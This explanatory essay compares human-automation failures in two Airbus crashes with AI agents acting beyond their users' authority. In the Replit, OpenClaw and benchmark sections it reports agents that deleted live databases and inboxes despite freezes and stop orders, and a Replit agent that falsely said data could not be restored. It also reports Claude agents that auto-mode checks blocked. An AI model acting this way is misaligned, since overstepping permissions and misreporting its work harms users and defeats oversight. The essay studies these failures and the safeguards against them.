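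The Commission of Investigation published its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) 22 months after the accident. In the chapter on causes, available in English as the FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), the commission calls a mistake over the mode or the number "quite probable" but doesn't treat it as established.

The instruments showed other signs of the problem, including a steep nose-down attitude and rising airspeed. But a late change of runway had left the aircraft off its approach track, and the pilots were suddenly very busy. The commission concluded that both concentrated on horizontal navigation and left the vertical path entirely to the automation. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The aircraft hit the mountain about 15 seconds later. The accident closely fits the account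 of complacency based on competing tasks.

Airbus later changed the display to show the rate as "-3300". An approval screen could similarly display "deletes 48,000 files" beside a command in which one character determines whether it deletes a single folder or the whole disk.

At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the pilots noticed the wrong mode almost at once. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach by hand and accidentally triggered a go-around, the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the 100 seconds that followed:

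1. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode, and twice more warned that it was still active.
2. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, possibly to help the aircraft return to its descent path. In go-around mode, the autopilots commanded a climb.
3. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. The autopilots countered by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, almost to its nose-up limit.
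4. The pilots disconnected the autopilots after about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed near its limit.
5. A safety function designed to prevent stalls added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The commission thought the captain either didn't realise the autopilots were on or believed that pushing the wheel would override them, perhaps because of earlier experience on the Boeing 747. Like the pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator, this crew had trouble predicting what the automation would do.

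In both accidents, an alarm that might have helped was missing, partly because of earlier unwanted alarms. Air Inter had no ground-proximity warning on its A320s, and early versions of the system gave many false warnings in 1970s trials. The A300 originally sounded a warning whenever the stabiliser kept moving. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound from all flight on autopilot. Reviewers who become reluctant to refuse after many false alarms similarly reduce false alarms at the risk of missing a real problem, though they may not realise it.

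Airbus had also designed a change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Three similar incidents had occurred since 1985, but Airbus had only recommended the change. China Airlines had put it off until the computers needed repair. The French authorities made it mandatory after the crash.

### Two agents that went ahead

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a written directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

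Lemkin seems to have learned of the deletion only afterwards. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the database. He believed it at first, but the restore function worked when he tried it. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

The evidence comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was a demonstration, though the deleted data was real. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, since it may not reflect the process that led to the deletion.

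In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by Willison. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But on her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages.

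Yue's screenshot shows the commands arriving on her phone, including one with a note about trashing everything older than a certain date that wasn't on her keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what was going on, told the agent not to do that and then twice told it to stop, but it kept going. She ran to the computer hosting it and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the processes. Goldman writes that she lost the entire inbox, while Windows Central says she lost a large part of it.

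| Case | What the person could see | What they believed | Time available | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Probably "-33" on the panel, and signs of a steep descent | Probably that they had set an angle | About 45 seconds | Yes, but they noticed too late |
| Nagoya | The mode, but no clear sign of the stabiliser's movement | Possibly that the autopilots were off or would give way | 100 seconds | They disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed near its limit |
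| Replit | Apparently nothing until after the deletion | That the freeze would hold, then that the data was gone | None before the deletion | No, but Lemkin could restore the data |
| Yue's inbox | The commands as they ran | That the agent would wait | A few minutes | Only at the computer itself |

The accounts of the out-of-the-loop problem explain the aviation cases much better than the agent cases. At Strasbourg and Nagoya, the pilots could intervene but didn't notice the problem or didn't understand it. Yue noticed, understood and refused within a few minutes, but her refusal had no effect, so more vigilance that evening would not have helped much. Complacency may have played a part earlier, when she connected her real inbox. She called this a "rookie mistake", and weeks of success on a small inbox had probably made it seem safe.

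### Instructions and software

Lemkin and Yue had each instructed their agent to get approval before acting, but nothing blocked the agent from acting without it. The classic studies don't cover this failure, because the consent requirement in a cockpit or control room was built into the machine. Pilots could misunderstand what they were consenting to, but the automation still requested their consent.

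A language model can lose an instruction during normal operation. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Yue believes that her large inbox triggered compaction and that her instruction disappeared in the process. A small test inbox would not have exposed the fault.

Experimental evidence supports this explanation. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined agents that continued a task from a model-written summary. In the clearest failures, a user had given permission and later withdrawn it, but the summary left out the withdrawal. Across two sets of tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs when the summaries contained unsupported claims of permission. Replacing those claims with neutral wording reduced this to 7, and agents that received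 the full history took none. The models were small, the improvement came entirely from one of them, and the researchers combined the two sets after seeing the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the failure happens than of how common it is in current products.

With an enforced gate, the software around the model won't run the command without approval, even if the model has lost every instruction it received. Killing the process likewise stopped the agent regardless of the model's output, whereas Yue's messages only added text to the model's input.

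The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's conclusion that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one, and its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published application. This separation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it.

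An instruction to ask for approval works only if the agent asks and the four conditions for a gate also hold. In the first worked example, the reviewer stopped about 66% of harmful requests. If the agent asked before only nine in ten harmful actions, the reviewer would stop about 59% of all harmful actions. The agent may also be most likely to lose the instruction in long tasks, which are the hardest for a reviewer to follow.

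Software enforcement has gaps too, including the broad permission rules that many users write. Anthropic's auto mode ignores rules that would allow arbitrary programs to run, so these commands still go to the classifier. The classifier is designed to block some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside address, even if the user approves them. To carry out those actions, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

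Anthropic also describes three occasions when auto mode blocked its own staff's agents. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units, which would have interrupted model training on hundreds of chips. These cases show that auto mode can stop serious mistakes, but a company promoting a safeguard has little reason to publish cases where the safeguard failed.

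Because agents can act so quickly, enforcing limits before an agent acts is more important than a stop button. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. If that rate is right, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600 files.

### How often agents exceed their authority

A single case can disprove a guarantee. Yue's inbox showed that telling an agent to wait doesn't ensure that it will. Cases can also reveal a mechanism, such as compaction, that researchers can then test. They can't show how often such failures happen, because that requires knowing how many similar sessions went well, and people rarely post about those.

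In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina published *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a test with a known number of runs. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their users' instructions, rebuilt them as simulated tasks, and made 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. Each task specified what the user had asked for, what counted as completing the task and which actions would exceed the user's permission.

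The researchers ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately used no access controls to block the forbidden actions, so only the user's words limited what the agent could do. Another model played the user and answered any questions the agent asked. A separate model judged the runs, and a human checker agreed with its verdict on unauthorised actions in 97 of 100 cases.

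Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6%), so defences against attackers would still leave many violations.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, effort and type of task, but agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits of their authority were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas real reviewers approve some.

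The 19.2% rate of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues report is for difficult situations, not everyday work, because the tasks came from cases in which agents had already overstepped and each included some pressure to do so. It therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Many of the violations, such as reacting to a user's own post without permission, also caused no direct harm. On the other hand, the judge counted only violations that the researchers had specified in advance, and the tasks were too short to test what happens when an instruction gets lost over several hours.

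Stronger models may follow instructions about authority more reliably. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on business tasks. In 32.8% of the runs where they lacked permission, agents caused harm before they had enough evidence about their authority. The rate was lower for two OpenAI models, Astra (7.2%) and Sol (9.7%). Even at those rates, an instruction would be a poor substitute for an enforced limit on a live database.

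### Comparing sessions flagged for review

Neither benchmark involved real users approving actions. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had allowed it to analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

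Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and flagging may have worked differently in the two modes. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command sometimes triggered a flag, auto mode would have had the slightly higher rate of serious unrequested harm: about 7.2 per 10,000 sessions, compared with 6.3 in manual mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out.

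Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, and a mistake in that work would do more damage however carefully they reviewed it. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to such systems. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a broad permission rule, in which case nobody saw a prompt.

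The result is evidence against the idea that manual approval reliably prevents serious harm, because such harm occurred in sessions that used it. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode caused the lower figure. Anthropic's controlled study with paid testers supports the classifier more strongly, because it tested both checks on the same commands. To measure the difference in real work, a company could randomly assign willing users to either mode and grade a random sample of all their sessions, including those its safety systems never flagged.
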